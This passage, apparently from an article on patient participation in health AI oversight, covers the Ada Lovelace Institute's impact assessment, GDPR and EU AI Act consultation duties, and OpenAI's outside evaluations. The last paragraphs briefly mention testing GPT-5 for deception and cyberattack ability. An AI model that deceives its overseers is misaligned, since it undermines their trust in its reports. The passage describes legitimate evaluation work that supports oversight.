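The Ada Lovelace Institute designed a process that gives patients' views more weight. Its 2022 report *Algorithmic impact assessment: a case study in healthcare* describes the process for the National Medical Imaging Platform, a planned NHS collection of medical images. A developer that wanted the images would first write an assessment of the harms its AI system could cause, then discuss them with patients and members of the public in a workshop. The developer would then revise the assessment and submit it to a committee, which could refuse access to the data. The NHS would publish the assessment,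 and the developer would have to keep it up to date.

Most participatory projects lack the power to refuse. The NHS announced a pilot in 2022, but there is no known published evidence that the process changed a product or led to a refusal. The process would also be hard to apply to consumer health assistants, because their users hand over their records individually and there is no committee that could refuse.

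### What the law requires

European law gives affected people a limited right to be consulted. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to assess the risks before it processes personal data in ways likely to be high-risk, which includes using health data on a large scale. The organisation must seek the views of the people concerned, or their representatives, "where appropriate" (Article 35(9)), but it can limit this to protect commercial interests, the public interest or security. European regulators advise organisations to record their reasons if they do not ask people for their views, or if they go against them.

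This duty could cover bystanders, because the law protects anyone whose personal data an organisation processes, whether or not they have an account. If Ruth's mother lived in Europe, a company that took the article seriously would have to consider people in her position. But companies generally do not have to publish these assessments, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a company asked anybody.

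Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk AI system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies mainly to public bodies and private companies that provide public services, and to organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. These organisations must identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific harms those groups could suffer. The Act's preamble suggests that they could involve representatives of those groups, but Article 27 does not require it. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it until 2 December 2027. It could cover a public hospital that uses AI to prioritise emergency patients, but probably not a general health assistant that people use at home.

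Neither law would help Ruth if she lived in the United States, where companies first launched the assistants that connect to medical records. Outside scrutiny there depends largely on what companies volunteer. OpenAI arranged outside tests of GPT-5's autonomy, capacity for deception, and ability to plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced closer arrangements with four organisations. METR and Apollo Research test AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, while Transluce and Goodfire develop ways to examine how models work. All four can publish their findings independently, although OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Few workshop participants have had both that access and that freedom to publish, but all four are technical specialists and none represents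 patients.
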